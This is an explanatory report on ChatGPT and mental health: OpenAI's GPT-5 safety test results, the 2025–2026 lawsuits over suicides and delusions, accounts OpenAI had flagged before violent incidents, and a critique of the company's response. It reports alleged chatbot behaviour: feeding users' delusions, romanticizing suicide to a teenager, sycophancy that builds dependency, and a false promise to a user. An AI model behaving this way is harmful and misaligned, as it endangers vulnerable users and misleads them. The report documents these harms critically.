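OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update to GPT-5 and reported a 65% to 80% reduction in answers that fell short of its standards. The Decoder and heise online's *ChatGPT* give results for three kinds of conversation.

| Subject | Desired answers before the update | After | Fall in undesired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
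| Psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Emotional dependency | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The last column follows from the other two. For suicide, the share of undesired answers fell from 23% to 9%.

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. The "before" column is still alarming because it describes GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August as an improvement. If GPT-5 handled only 27% of the test conversations about psychosis or mania properly, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o without fixing much of the problem.

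Outside researchers also found improvement. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier study found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. The Stanford psychiatrists who had found GPT-5 weak in long conversations praised its specific advice on conditions such as depression. OpenAI reported that the October version was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but results in *DelusionEval* did not improve sharply until GPT-5.4.

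In 2026, OpenAI began using tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It reported that its safety summaries, notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next, improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. The company called recognizing risks that emerge over time "a difficult, long-term challenge."

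OpenAI also faced commercial pressure against restricting ChatGPT. The Decoder mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. On October 14, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions in most cases. On October 27, the company published the test results, in which the updated model failed in 9% of the conversations about suicide.

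Turley's "Code Orange" message, from the same month, shows that managers saw the safer model as a commercial disadvantage within three months of its release. It doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to gain users.

### The lawsuits by late 2026

On November 6, 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. Four sued over the suicides of relatives, one of whom was 17. The other three, including Brooks, said ChatGPT had caused their delusions. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), their lawyers wrote that all seven cases and the Raines' case involved GPT-4o.

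The four families whose relatives died also accused OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Intent is hard to prove against a company that told its model not to do either. The families' claims that the product was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users don't require proof that it intended anyone to die.

On February 3, 2026, the court agreed to coordinate 12 cases so that one judge could manage the shared evidence and legal questions. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a judge took over, which particularly disadvantaged the Raines because they had sued first. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, and that Microsoft is also a defendant.

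By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims would fail and the families would have to prove negligence. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case treated that app as a product for claims about its design, but California's courts don't have to follow that ruling.

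Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A lawsuit alleges that he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, and that it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. If the full transcripts support these claims, the failure continued after OpenAI had retired the model that the earlier suits blame and had announced safeguards following Adam's death.

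A federal case is also going ahead. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man with paranoid delusions, killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the second case because it resembled the first. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused. He reasoned that a chatbot might encourage violence toward others without encouraging suicide, or the reverse, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault.

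*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight attorneys general accuse OpenAI mainly of telling the public, and especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion build dependency. A state that argues deception may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so these suits could succeed even if the families' claims fail on causation.

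### Users OpenAI had already flagged

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems detected an account whose user appeared to be planning gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed the ban to Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

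OpenAI said that the account had not met its threshold, a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others," The Standard reports. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. The suspect then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting.

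OpenAI admits the ban and its failure to call the police, but the overruled recommendation is still an allegation. If it is true, this case is far more damaging to OpenAI than Adam Raine's, because employees read the messages, understood the danger and said so. In April 2026, Altman wrote to the community, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

Another case suggests that human review can make matters worse. A woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. According to her complaint, as described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), software deactivated his account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons," and an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. The account allegedly contained the names of people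 he was targeting. Doe also says OpenAI did nothing after she sent it a notice of abuse.

OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation. If the complaint is accurate, the company had enough information to investigate eight months earlier. On April 13, a judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked, without deciding who was right.

OpenAI has a stronger defense in cases where it had not flagged anyone. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

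There are good reasons not to report every alarming chat to the police. Most people who write about violence or suicide never act on it, and a visit from armed officers can endanger someone in a mental health crisis. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is defensible for suicidal users, who are more likely to need a doctor or a friend than a police officer, but it doesn't apply to someone who has named the people they want to kill.

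### Speed, candor and adequacy

OpenAI was slow to act on the warnings it received but responded quickly to the Raine family's lawsuit. Executives knew about the strange conversations by the end of March 2025. The company took another 126 days to admit publicly that GPT-4o could miss signs of delusion, and 148 to admit that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. A prompt response might not have saved Adam Raine, who died within weeks of the emails, but it could have helped people who were harmed that summer. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced a plan within a week and launched parental controls within five weeks.

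OpenAI was only partly candid. The August admission and the October estimates were more revealing than anything Character.AI published about its users, and OpenAI made the admission on the day a grieving family sued, when it had strong legal reasons to say nothing. But it never published a dated account of what it knew, and the public learned about the March emails and the gaps in monitoring from the New York Times. Altman's claim to have mitigated the serious problems was premature, and blaming a dead teenager for breaking the terms of use made the company's earlier expressions of concern harder to believe.

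OpenAI's remedies were substantial but late and incomplete. Newer models handle crises much better, and OpenAI now searches for signs of self-harm, but it should have started doing so before it had hundreds of millions of users. The Habib case will test whether the remaining weakness in long conversations is still deadly. OpenAI also needed a reliable way for people to report harm. Brooks received a false promise from ChatGPT and automated replies from customer support, and Jane Doe says her notice of abuse led to nothing. OpenAI could have added a button that sent a conversation to a trained reviewer, who would reply within a day when someone's safety was at stake. This would have cost far less than retraining a model.
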